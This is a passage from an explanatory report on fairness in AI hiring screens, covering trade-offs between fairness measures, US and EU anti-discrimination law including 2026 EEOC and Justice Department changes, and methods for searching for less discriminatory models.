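To equalize selection rates without changing group A's results, the employer must advance 12 more people from group B. Only 6 of the rejected applicants from that group are capable, so at least 6 of the 12 would not do the job well. If 4 of the 12 are capable, error rates will differ between the groups. The screen will reject 7% of capable applicants from group B and 20% from group A. It will also advance 31% of the applicants from group B who can't do the job, compared with 20% from group A.

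A short formula gives the size of the conflict. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap in selection rates equals the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the rates at which the screen advances capable and incapable applicants. Here that is (0.50 − 0.30) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12, or 12 percentage points. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the screen advances capable and incapable applicants at the same rate, which would make the screen no better than a lottery.

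Weaker standards can be met at the same time. Equality of opportunity, as Hertweck and colleagues define it, requires only that capable people from each group have the same chance of advancing. The employer could keep that chance at 80% and still advance 50 people from each group, but it would have to advance 26 of the 70 people from group B who can't do the job (37%). Many of those 26 might soon lose the job. Another measure, the share of advanced people who turn out to be capable, is unequal even in the original screen, at 80% for group A and 63% for group B.

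The arithmetic doesn't show which measure to prefer. It also relies on base rates that a biased measure of success can distort, as cost did in the health care algorithm. If supervisors rate group B's work unfairly, a screen with equal error rates, as measured against those ratings, will repeat the unfairness.

Another way to choose is by how much each decision improves people's lives. *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization* (2024) does this with alpha fairness, a family of formulas for adding up individual welfare. At an alpha of 0, only total welfare matters, and higher values give more weight to people who have less. At an alpha of 1, known as proportional fairness, doubling one person's welfare from 10 to 20 counts as much as doubling another's from 50 to 100.

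Equal selection rates typically corresponded to an alpha well below 1. Proportional fairness, where alpha equals 1, often required selecting the protected group at a higher rate than everyone else, although it could require a lower rate if selection harmed some of the group's members, for example by giving them loans they couldn't repay. The analysis also treats equal error rates as a measure of accuracy only, not of fairness. These results suggest that fairness can require more than equal selection rates, but they depend on estimates of what a job or loan is worth to each person, which few employers or lenders have.

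### The leveling-down objection

Any rule that demands only equality can be satisfied by making someone worse off. Suppose a medical model detects a disease in 90% of patients who have it in one group and 70% in another. Lowering the first group's rate to 70% would equalize the rates, but it would leave more people untreated without helping anyone.

Philosophers have long used this objection against egalitarianism, and Temkin credits Derek Parfit with naming it. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell apply it to machine learning. They argue that researchers often impose equality by default, without the measurement or analysis needed to justify the losses. They propose setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group and improving the system until each group meets it. In the medical example, a minimum of 80% would require better detection for the second group and give no reason to worsen it for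 the first.

One reply is that equality can be one value among several. Hertweck and colleagues note that the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin defend equality as an account of justice even when it involves leveling down, but they do so before weighing it against other values. Someone can think the equal medical model is better in one respect and still refuse to use it.

Another reply is to replace equality with a different goal, such as making the worst-off as well off as possible (maximin) or making sure everyone has enough (sufficientarianism). Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food to survive, with only 40 units available. If each person got four units, everyone would die, but unequal shares could save eight. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps equality as the goal but adds a baseline for each group that the correction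 may not go below. If each baseline is set at what the group already has, leveling down becomes impossible.

These replies work best when one group can gain without another losing. Better diagnosis can help everyone, but hiring usually involves a fixed number of jobs. The corrected screen gives 180 more places to group B and 180 fewer to group A. This isn't leveling down in the strict sense, because group B gains. The leveling-down objection applies much better to the automatic reversals Barach tested, which would have roughly halved total approvals. It also applies to closing a pay gap by cutting men's wages, which US equal-pay law forbids.

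Setting a floor doesn't avoid the trade-off in hiring either. Suppose the employer keeps advancing 1,800 people from group A to interviews and raises group B's number from 720 to 1,200, so that both groups advance at a rate of 30%. Nobody loses an interview, but if managers still have 504 jobs to fill and hire from both groups at the same rate, hires from group A fall from 360 to about 302. Raising group B's interview rate only moves the loss to the hiring stage unless the employer also creates more jobs. The objection is therefore a good reason to report each group's gains and losses alongside the ratio, but it doesn't show that group A's current share of the jobs is the right one.

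### What people regard as fair

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments that tested how US residents see part of this dispute. In one, 598 people read about an algorithm that helped companies choose whom to interview. In the other, 595 read about one that helped courts decide whom to release on bail.

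The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four descriptions of an algorithm. The "affirmative" algorithm favored members of historically disadvantaged groups over similar people from other groups, and the "discriminatory" one favored members of historically advantaged groups. The "fair" one was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group. A control description gave no information about groups. Participants rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how much they trusted and supported it. Before this, some had read about past discrimination in hiring or bail decisions and rated how fair such decisions were, some had only rated their fairness, and others had done neither.

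In both experiments, participants rated the fair algorithm above the affirmative and discriminatory ones on every measure. The affirmative algorithm came second of these three for hiring, but for bail, participants rated it about as poorly as the discriminatory one.

Participants disagreed about the affirmative algorithms, which the averages don't show. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. In the bail experiment, the clearer division was by race, and white participants viewed the affirmative algorithm less favorably than other participants did. Gender made no significant difference to the ratings in either experiment.

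These divisions were small compared with the broad agreement. The type of algorithm explained 14% to 19% of the variation in hiring ratings not explained by other factors, while differences in its effect by political views explained only 2% to 3%.

Reading about past discrimination didn't significantly change participants' views of the algorithms. Lima and colleagues think people may disagree because they have different groups in mind. The descriptions didn't name any groups, and when asked who had been marginalized, liberals were more likely to mention racial minorities, women, and lesbian, gay and transgender people. An employer that justifies a correction by citing past discrimination in general terms may therefore persuade few people who don't already agree.

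The study supports the process argument less than its headline result suggests. In the study, "fair" meant giving similar people the same chance, and participants did not rate an algorithm that equalized selection rates. They also didn't have to say whether two people were similar if their work histories differed because of earlier discrimination, which is the point on which the process and outcome arguments differ.

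### Whether 27% and 22.5% is enough

Chance can't explain the corrected screen's remaining gap of about 5.1 standard deviations, so anyone who considers the correction sufficient must show that the gap reflects ability to do this job. Suppose the corrected screen advances 60% of capable applicants and 10% of the others in both groups. It would advance 27% of group A and 22.5% of group B only if 34% of group A and 25% of group B were capable. If 30.4% of each group were capable, the same screen would advance 25.2% of both groups. It would then advance 1,008 people from group B, 108 more than at the 22.5% rate.

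The employer has no evidence yet for either pair of figures. It could start gathering some by advancing a random sample of applicants below the cutoff in each group and comparing how well those it hires do the job. That comparison would need a fair measure of performance. The employer would also need to look for another screen that selects equally capable people and leaves a smaller gap between the groups. If it found one and kept the current correction anyway, it could no longer rely on the process argument, because the job wouldn't justify the remaining barrier.

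Someone who thinks the correction is insufficient has to show that discrimination caused the gap and explain why this employer should repair it. The best evidence would be the employer's own conduct. If the employer had refused for years to train people from group B and its screen now favored applicants with that training, the case would closely resemble the one at Bogalusa, and even a strict believer in corrective justice should want more done.

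The argument for equal rates is weaker if schools or other employers caused the gap. Equalizing the rates would move 108 interview places from group A to group B, or about 22 jobs if one interview in five leads to a hire. The people who lost those jobs may have done nothing wrong, and the people who gained them might not be the ones harmed by earlier discrimination. An advocate of equal rates would have to show that the added candidates could do the work and that the transfer is fair. Paid training or wider recruitment might be easier to defend, because the employer would bear more of the burden.

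## What US law lets an organization change on its own

An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.60 can break Title VII in two ways. If it keeps the screen and can't justify it, rejected applicants from group B can sue for disparate impact. If it raises the ratio by choosing people because they belong to group B, the applicants it passes over can sue for disparate treatment. The Supreme Court held in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that plaintiffs from a majority group don't have to meet a higher evidentiary standard.

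Courts have left employers some room to act between these two risks. Employers have much more room when they change a rule for everyone than when they choose people by group.

### Voluntary plans that favor a group

The Supreme Court approved a voluntary racial preference in *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). At a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, only 5 of 273 skilled craftworkers were Black, although Black people made up about 39% of the local workforce. Kaiser and the union started a training program and reserved half the places for Black workers until their share of the craft jobs roughly matched their share of the local workforce. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued and lost. The Court reasoned that the plan opened jobs long closed to Black workers, still gave half the places to white workers, did not require firing anyone,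 and would end once the imbalance was gone.

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) applied the same approach to sex. Men held all 238 skilled craft jobs at a county agency in California. When a road dispatcher job opened, Paul Johnson scored 75 in an interview and Diane Joyce scored 73. The agency counted sex as one factor and promoted Joyce. The Court upheld the decision because both candidates were qualified, Johnson kept his existing job, and the agency had reserved no fixed number of places for women. The agency didn't have to show that it had discriminated in the past. The Court decided the case only under Title VII, and a public employer that uses race must also satisfy the Constitution.

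ASE's *What's New at the EEOC* summarizes the two rulings as a test that requires the employer to identify a "manifest imbalance" in a traditionally segregated type of job, adopt a temporary and narrow measure, and avoid unnecessary harm to other workers' interests.

The invented employer would struggle to meet this test. Group B makes up 40% of its applicants and about 29% of its hires, far from the near-total exclusion at Kaiser or in the California agency. The employer's audit also doesn't show that anyone ever segregated these jobs.

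### The New Haven exams

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading case on correcting a disparity after the results are known. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. The gaps on the lieutenant's exam were wider. City rules limited promotions to the top scorers, so no Black candidate could fill any of the 15 posts then open.

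Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city threw the results out. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four.

The majority held that the city had rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, which is disparate treatment. An employer can justify such a step only if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The employer needs more than a sincere fear of a lawsuit, but it doesn't have to prove that it would lose one.

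New Haven had strong evidence of a disparity and weak evidence on everything else:

- The company that wrote the exams had interviewed and observed officers at work and based the questions on what they did. The city never asked for the technical report that would have described how well the exams measured the job.
- Witnesses had suggested giving more weight to the oral exam, grouping similar scores together, or testing candidates in simulated emergencies. The majority found no strong evidence that any of these would have been equally valid and available to the city at the time.

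Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have asked only whether the city had good cause to believe the exams would fail a challenge. She thought the city did, partly because a union contract set the written exam at 60% of the score and nobody had studied whether that was the right weight.

The invented employer is in much the same position as New Haven, with an impact ratio of 0.60 and no study of whether the screen picks good workers. Its gap of 13.5 standard deviations makes the disparity more certain but doesn't help prove the other two parts of the claim. To build a strong basis in evidence, the employer could test whether the screen's scores predict performance among the people it hired, or show that the corrected screen chooses equally capable people.

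Winning one of these lawsuits doesn't prevent the other. After *Ricci*, a Black firefighter named Michael Briscoe sued New Haven over the same exams. He had the highest oral score of the 77 candidates for lieutenant but ranked 24th overall, and he argued that the 60% weight on the written exam had an unlawful disparate impact. A federal appeals court let his case go forward in 2011.

### Designing a new rule and discarding old results

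The majority in *Ricci* also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer people of every race a fair opportunity. The problem was discarding the results after candidates had studied for months and the city had seen who passed.

In a later case, *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white police captain sued after the city replaced an older promotion list, which would have benefited him, with one based on a new exam. He lost because the city had spent more than a year overhauling its exams in general, rather than throwing out one set of results because of the race of the people at the top.

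For the invented employer, using the corrected screen on next year's applicants looks like Buffalo's change, while canceling this year's list of 2,520 people looks more like New Haven's. Applicants usually don't know an AI screen's criteria and can't study for it, so they have less to lose from a change than the firefighters did. But someone already invited to interview has a stronger complaint than someone who hasn't applied yet.

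A settlement can run into the same problem. In 1996 the federal government sued New York City's Board of Education over its recruiting and exams for school custodians. The settlement gave permanent jobs and backdated seniority to named custodians who were Black, Hispanic, Asian or female. White men who had been ahead of these custodians objected, because seniority affected transfers and layoffs.

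In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), a federal appeals court held that *Weber* and *Johnson* didn't cover these awards. Those cases involved plans that changed how an employer would choose people in the future, while the settlement gave benefits to particular people after the old system had produced its results. The city therefore needed a strong basis in evidence that it was liable and that its race- or sex-conscious remedy was necessary. The court struck down part of the settlement, even though the federal government had agreed to it.

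### Adjusting scores by group

Congress has prohibited one kind of correction outright. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

The target was race norming. The US Employment Service gave job seekers an aptitude test and reported how each person ranked within their own racial group. A Black applicant who did better than 70% of Black test takers received the same score as a white applicant who did better than 70% of white test takers, even if their raw scores were far apart.

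The ban doesn't stop an employer from changing the scoring for everyone. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted banding, which treats everyone within a narrow range of scores as tied. But it warned that banding adopted just to make one group's scores look higher would break the law.

The law is less settled on whether a résumé score is an "employment related test," because Congress wrote the ban with written exams in mind. An employer would be unwise to rely on that uncertainty, since a screen that ranks applicants and rejects those below a cutoff serves the same purpose as an exam. Even if the ban didn't apply, choosing people by group would still be disparate treatment.

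### The EEOC's template and its withdrawal

From 1979 until 2026, employers also had an official template for voluntary action. The EEOC's affirmative action guidelines described a plan with three parts:

1. In a reasonable self-analysis, the employer checks whether its practices tend to harm a group.
2. The results give it a reasonable basis for acting. It doesn't have to show that it has violated Title VII, and it can act even if it might have a good defense.
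3. It takes reasonable action, which can include goals and timetables that take account of race, sex or national origin.

An employer that wrote and dated such a plan and followed the guidelines in good faith could use that as a defense if someone sued. Section 713(b) of Title VII protects people who rely on the EEOC's written interpretations, even if a court later rejects them.

The invented employer's audit alone would probably have satisfied the first two parts, which shows how much the template differed from *Ricci*. The guidelines also encouraged employers to consider the effects of discrimination "by other persons or institutions". That gave some official support to the argument that an employer should help correct harm it didn't cause.

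On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind the guidelines. The EEOC (2026) said they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with Supreme Court rulings that protect every individual equally. According to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, the agency published the change on July 6 without asking for public comment. Employers can still use the good-faith defense for past actions but not for new ones.

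The loss may be modest, because the EEOC found no court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer. Employers that were never sued may still have found them reassuring. The EEOC took no position on whether *Weber* and *Johnson* are still good law.

### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

The EEOC's vote followed a June 9 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. The opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), concludes that the EEOC has been applying disparate-impact law unconstitutionally. It argues that nearly every hiring rule affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race, and that the Constitution doesn't allow the government to pressure them into doing that.

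To avoid declaring the statute itself unconstitutional, the office reads it as a way to uncover practices that are likely to involve intentional discrimination. It places three limits on liability:

1. An employer has to show only that its practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumed to be related to the job.
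2. The people suing must show that a particular practice caused the disparity, starting with their first complaint to the court.
3. They must also prove that another practice would serve the employer equally well, including on cost, with less disparate impact. If the comparison is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

In the invented employer's case, rejected applicants could still meet the second limit, because the whole gap comes from one screen. The other two limits would help the employer a great deal, because it could probably call the screen a reasonable way to handle 10,000 applications, and the applicants would have to prove that the corrected screen works just as well.

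The causation limit has the best legal support, since the Supreme Court adopted it in 1989 and Congress kept it when it amended Title VII in 1991. The other two fit less well with the statute and the case law:

- The office lists high school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes to be job-related, although the Supreme Court struck down that very requirement in *Griggs*.
- The statute makes claimants show an alternative only if the employer first justifies its practice. The office would make them show one in every case.
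- For the meaning of an alternative practice, Congress directed courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989. The office relies partly on *Wards Cove v. Atonio*, which the Supreme Court decided the next day, although it also cites similar reasoning from a 1988 case.

Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, objects to weakening disparate-impact law just as employers are adopting AI. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she argues that Title VII sets the right test for any screening tool, which is whether it measures what the job requires. She warns that without this test, AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain. Supporters of the opinion, such as the conservative Center for Equal Opportunity, think it will let employers judge people on ability without worrying about quotas.

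The opinion could also affect employers that correct a disparity with a neutral rule. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. On this view, the invented employer could adopt the corrected screen because it predicts performance better, but not because it advances 180 more people from group B. This view is hard to reconcile with *Ricci*, which lets an employer consider fairness to every race when it designs a test. The office relies partly on a nonbinding dissent by Justice Alito from a decision not to hear a school admissions case.

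The office takes a similarly strict view of what courts may order. It says that a remedy that considers race must correct specific, identified instances of past "[intentional]" discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. The bracketed word is missing where the office quotes the same standard elsewhere in the opinion. Including it would allow a court to use race in a remedy only after finding intentional discrimination. Without it, a proven case of disparate impact might also qualify, because disparate impact violates a statute too. Orders that pay identified victims or replace an unlawful test don't need to consider race, so this limit mostly affects hiring targets.

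The opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, private plaintiffs or states. Later administrations can overrule it, as Kim and Eisler point out. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026), lawyers and economists advised employers to keep checking their data. One of them, Stefanie Camfield, noted that courts are unlikely to hear many disputes over decisions employers make now before President Trump's term ends. An employer that relaxes its rules now could therefore face a later administration that reads the law differently.

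### The Uniform Guidelines on testing

The opinion also called the 1978 Uniform Guidelines unlawful. These contain the four-fifths rule and describe how an employer can validate a test by showing that it measures or predicts job performance. The office objected to the amount of paperwork, which includes 19 to 34 "essential" items for each type of validation study.

The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines without asking for public comment. Its agenda set a target of November 2026 for a final rule, to take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360 reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. A separate EEOC proposal to end the guidelines' recordkeeping requirements must go through public comment. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, has removed the guidelines from its own hiring regulations.

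If the EEOC withdraws the guidelines, employers will still have to justify practices that have a disparate impact, but they will lose an accepted method of doing so. Ogletree Deakins thinks courts may continue to apply the same principles, because decades of research and case law support them. It therefore advises employers to keep their validation records even if the government stops requiring them.

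### Private lawsuits and state rules

Private plaintiffs can still bring the claims that federal agencies have dropped. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's software discriminated against him, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). In 2024 the court allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers using its software. A vendor can therefore face a suit along with its customers.

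In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss further claims, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). These include disability discrimination and violations of California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). The ruling doesn't decide whether the software discriminated. The nationwide collective action that the court approved in 2025 concerns age discrimination, which falls under a separate statute. The Justice Department states in its opinion that it doesn't address age claims.

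Several states have their own rules, and some of them deal with AI directly:

- California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. When someone sues, the evidence can include whether the employer tested for bias, what it found and how it responded. An audit that leads to no action could therefore hurt the employer.
- New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that also cover automated hiring tools.
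- Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, whatever the intent. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions.
- Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It exempted systems used only to test for bias or to widen a pool of applicants. Legislators later postponed the start date to June 2026, so employers should check which version now applies.

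State law can require more than federal law, but it can't authorize what Title VII forbids. An employer in Colorado couldn't use the state's exemption to defend a lower cutoff for one racial group. Lenders are subject to other statutes, and federal regulators changed the main credit rules in 2026.

### How EU law differs

European Union law allows a limited preference, called positive action, that US employers would find risky. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically promoted the woman when a man and a woman were equally qualified and women were underrepresented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because the employer still had to consider each candidate individually and could choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favor a less qualified candidate.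 Employers in the EU can therefore use positive action to choose between candidates of nearly equal merit, but not to make up for a clear difference.

EU law is stricter about the data needed to find a disparity. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organizations from processing data on race, health, religion and some other sensitive traits unless an exception applies. Sex isn't on that list. The AI Act of 2024 created an exception for companies that develop high-risk AI systems, which include hiring tools. These companies may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, wouldn't work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to more systems and to the organizations that use them.

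A US employer can usually collect applicants' race and sex for an audit, and federal rules have long required many employers to do so. The law mainly restricts using that information to decide who gets a job.

### Corrections ranked by legal exposure

Keeping an unjustified screen is also risky, because rejected applicants or a state agency could use the audit to show that the employer knew about the disparity. The corrections below are ordered from least to most legally risky under US federal law.

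1. **Removing an unjustified feature or repairing faulty data.** The change applies to everyone and makes the screen better at its job. An applicant who loses a place has lost only an advantage that had nothing to do with the work.
2. **Replacing the screen or lowering its cutoff for all future applicants.** *Ricci* leaves room for this. The risk grows if internal messages show that the employer was aiming for a particular racial balance, so it should test and record how well each option predicts performance.
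3. **Recruiting more widely.** Advertising in more places is fairly safe if anyone can apply. Training programs or internships open to only one group are much riskier. Even the wording of an advertisement can attract attention, because the EEOC's enforcement plan targets those that "encourage" certain groups to apply, according to ESG Dive.
4. **Re-scoring past applicants and inviting them to compete for new openings.** Nobody loses a job, and the employer can invite everyone the corrected screen would have advanced, including people from group A. But it is now acting on results it has already seen. If it invites only people from group B, it needs a strong basis in evidence.
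5. **Canceling a list or withdrawing offers.** This is what New Haven did. It takes something away from identifiable people, who have every reason to sue. An employer can defend it with solid evidence that the old screen was unlawful, but a low impact ratio isn't enough.
6. **Reserving places for a group or counting race or sex in someone's favor.** *Weber* and *Johnson* still allow some plans of this kind, but only in narrow circumstances. The EEOC no longer offers a good-faith defense, and the Justice Department suggests that later Supreme Court decisions may have fatally undercut both cases.
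7. **Using different cutoffs for different groups.** To advance 30% of group B without changing the scores, the invented employer would have to set that group's cutoff about 0.4 standard deviations below group A's. Title VII prohibits this by name if the screen counts as a test. A rejected applicant from group A whose score fell between the two cutoffs could prove the difference in treatment from the software's settings alone.

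## Replacing or repairing the model

Using a new screen for all future applicants is one of the legally safer corrections, but the employer still has to find a screen that chooses capable people. The employer has more options than it might expect, because many models can predict an outcome about equally well but select different people. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

### Equal accuracy with a smaller gap

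In the earlier example, each group had 100 applicants, and 50 from group A and 30 from group B would do the job well. Screen 1 below comes from that example. Screen 2 makes the same number of mistakes but distributes them differently.

| | Screen 1 | Screen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people advanced from A (of 50) | 40 | 37 |
| Other people advanced from A (of 50) | 10 | 7 |
| Capable people advanced from B (of 30) | 24 | 27 |
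| Other people advanced from B (of 70) | 14 | 17 |
| Total advanced | 88 | 88 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 160 | 160 |
| Impact ratio | 0.76 | 1.00 |

Each screen advances 88 people, 64 of whom can do the job, so overall accuracy gives an employer no reason to prefer either. Screen 2 wrongly rejects 26% of capable applicants from group A and 10% from group B, while Screen 1 wrongly rejects 20% from each group. Someone who judges fairness by error rates would therefore choose Screen 1.

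Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a firm whose model shows a disparity can almost always find an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. They don't promise a large improvement. A very accurate model makes few mistakes that could be redistributed, developers can't know in advance which change will help most, and a thorough search may cost more than a firm can afford.

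Some evidence suggests that the room for improvement can be large. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, retrained common types of model thousands of times on income, employment and mortgage data, changing only the random elements of training. The gap in selection rates between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy nearly always varied by less than five. But they trained each model on at most 3,000 records, and models trained on lenders' much larger datasets would probably differ less.

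### The search, step by step

A search for a less discriminatory alternative can follow six steps:

1. Choose the business measure and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any candidates. The invented employer might measure how often the model correctly predicts good job performance, and accept a loss of one percentage point.
2. Divide the past applications into three sets, one for training models, one for comparing them and one for a final test.
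3. Generate candidates by varying the inputs, the target, the type of model, its settings and the random seed.
4. Plot each candidate's accuracy against its disparity on the comparison set, and discard any candidate that another one beats on both. The candidates that remain form the Pareto frontier, where reducing the disparity further means giving up some accuracy.
5. Choose the candidate with the smallest disparity within the accepted loss, unless it creates a new disparity for some other group or predicts much less accurately for one.
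6. Run the chosen model once on the final test set.

Suppose the invented employer's search produced the following results, with every candidate advancing 2,520 people. The accuracy figures are only for illustration.

| | Accuracy | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current screen | 74.0% | 30% | 18% | 0.60 |
| Candidate X | 74.2% | 28% | 21% | 0.75 |
| Corrected screen | 73.6% | 27% | 22.5% | 0.83 |
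| Candidate Y | 71.9% | 26% | 24% | 0.92 |

Candidate X beats the current screen on both measures, so the employer has no good reason to keep the current one. An employer that accepts no loss of accuracy would choose X. One that tolerates a loss of up to one point would choose the corrected screen, and one that tolerates up to 2.5 points would choose Y. An employer that set its tolerance after seeing this table could justify any of the three.

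Lenders have done this kind of work for longer than most employers. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study of how lenders' fairness programs work in practice, found that search methods varied widely among lenders. A few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1% to 2% of the best. Several complained that regulators had never explained how to test for disparities.

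The final test matters because the best of many candidates is usually ahead partly by luck. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) measured this effect in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* by training 10,000 versions of each type of model on two public datasets. They repeatedly drew 100 of these versions, picked the one with the smallest gap on one set of people, and checked it on another set.

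On the larger dataset, Adult, the search reduced the gap on new people for all three types of model. For decision trees, the chosen model's gap was 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate's, with no significant loss of usefulness. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap shrank by about one point or less, and the chosen models were slightly more useful. For logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, the gap shrank by 1.7 points, but the chosen models were somewhat less useful.

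On a smaller dataset of German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement. The chosen model had the smallest gap on new people only about 1% of the time, as often as a random pick from 100 models would.

The invented employer could face a similar problem. Its final test set has 1,200 people from group A and 800 from group B, so the corrected screen's 4.5-point gap would have a margin of error of almost four points either way. The screen's accuracy figures would be even less certain, because they could cover only the 504 people the employer hired.

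### What to change in the model

Developers can generate candidate replacement models by retraining at random, but a change aimed at the cause of the disparity will often reduce it more. The main options differ in their requirements and the damage they can do.

| Change | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a different target | Records of an outcome closer to the real goal | The new outcome may have a bias of its own |
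| Remove or reweight inputs | A test of how each input affects accuracy and disparity | Other inputs may take over the removed one's role |
| Penalize disparity in training | The group membership of people in the training data | The model may reward traits merely because they reveal group |
| Lower one cutoff for everyone | The existing scores and time for more interviews | Managers may see many more unsuitable candidates |

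Changing the target doesn't always require new data. Black and colleagues describe models trained on US tax records that showed smaller disparities when they predicted how much money an audit would recover instead of whether there was any fraud. Because the two models predict different things, they shouldn't be compared by their accuracy on the old target. An employer considering a new target should decide how to compare the models before it sets how much loss in performance it will tolerate.

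Removing an input is simple, but a model can often reconstruct it from other inputs. If the hypothetical employer removes unbroken work history, the model may rely more on the number of past jobs or the time since graduation. The employer therefore has to retrain the model and measure the disparity again. If the input has some connection to the job, giving it less weight may preserve more accuracy than removing it.

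A penalty changes training from minimizing prediction error alone to minimizing the error plus a chosen weight multiplied by the gap in selection rates. In the illustration above, the current screen has an error of 0.260 and a gap of 0.12, and the corrected screen has an error of 0.264 and a gap of 0.045. With a weight of 0.02, the totals are 0.2624 and 0.2649, so training would favor the current screen. With a weight of 0.1, they are 0.2720 and 0.2685, so it would favor the corrected screen. The weight sets how much accuracy the employer will trade for a smaller gap, so developers usually try many weights.

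A fairness penalty uses group data during training, even if the model doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it makes a decision. Black and colleagues consider comparing finished models a neutral way to pursue equity, but they acknowledge that training a model to equalize selection rates may raise legal concerns. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion could count against either method.

Lowering the cutoff is the easiest change to make, but the extra interviews can be expensive. If the invented employer's scores form bell curves of equal width, it would have to advance about 72% of group A and 58% of group B to reach a ratio of 0.80. It would then interview roughly 6,600 people instead of 2,520. Separate cutoffs for each group would require far fewer interviews, but Title VII forbids them for employment tests.

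Trying other types of model adds little work to any of these changes. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this a horizontal search and demonstrates it on mortgage lending. Black and colleagues also suggest measuring disparity whenever a model's settings are tuned, since developers already test many combinations for accuracy. Collecting more data costs more but may pay for itself if it makes the model more accurate.

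### Proving that an alternative exists

A failed search for a less discriminatory model might mean that none exists or that nobody looked hard enough. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) offers a way to tell which is true for linear models, which add up weighted inputs to produce a score. The user sets limits on wrongful approvals and wrongful denials. An optimization program searches for the weights that give the smallest disparity within those limits, and either returns a better model or proves that there isn't one.

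The proof covers only linear models and one dataset. A lender that passes the test could still find a better model of another type. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) adds that such methods don't suit models that process free text or video interviews.

Laufer and colleagues explain why success on one dataset proves little. A rule could approve exactly the people who repaid in the lender's old data and everyone who has applied since. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless to a lender. No measurement on those two datasets can rule it out. Developers normally expose such a rule by testing it on people whose data wasn't used to create it, but in a lawsuit both sides may already have seen all the data.

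They therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate on future applicants and to have a significantly smaller disparity. Complex models can memorize their training data more easily, so whether the expectation is reasonable depends partly on the model's complexity, and a court would have to use judgment as well as numbers to decide.

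The purpose of the comparison also affects which data to use. To decide whether a firm did something wrong, Laufer and colleagues would use only the data the firm had when it built the model. Otherwise, claimants could pick a model that looked no better at the time but turned out better by luck. To choose a replacement, it makes sense to use all the data now available, including how the old model treated real applicants. The invented employer may therefore have good reason to adopt a new screen even if its choice of the old one was defensible.

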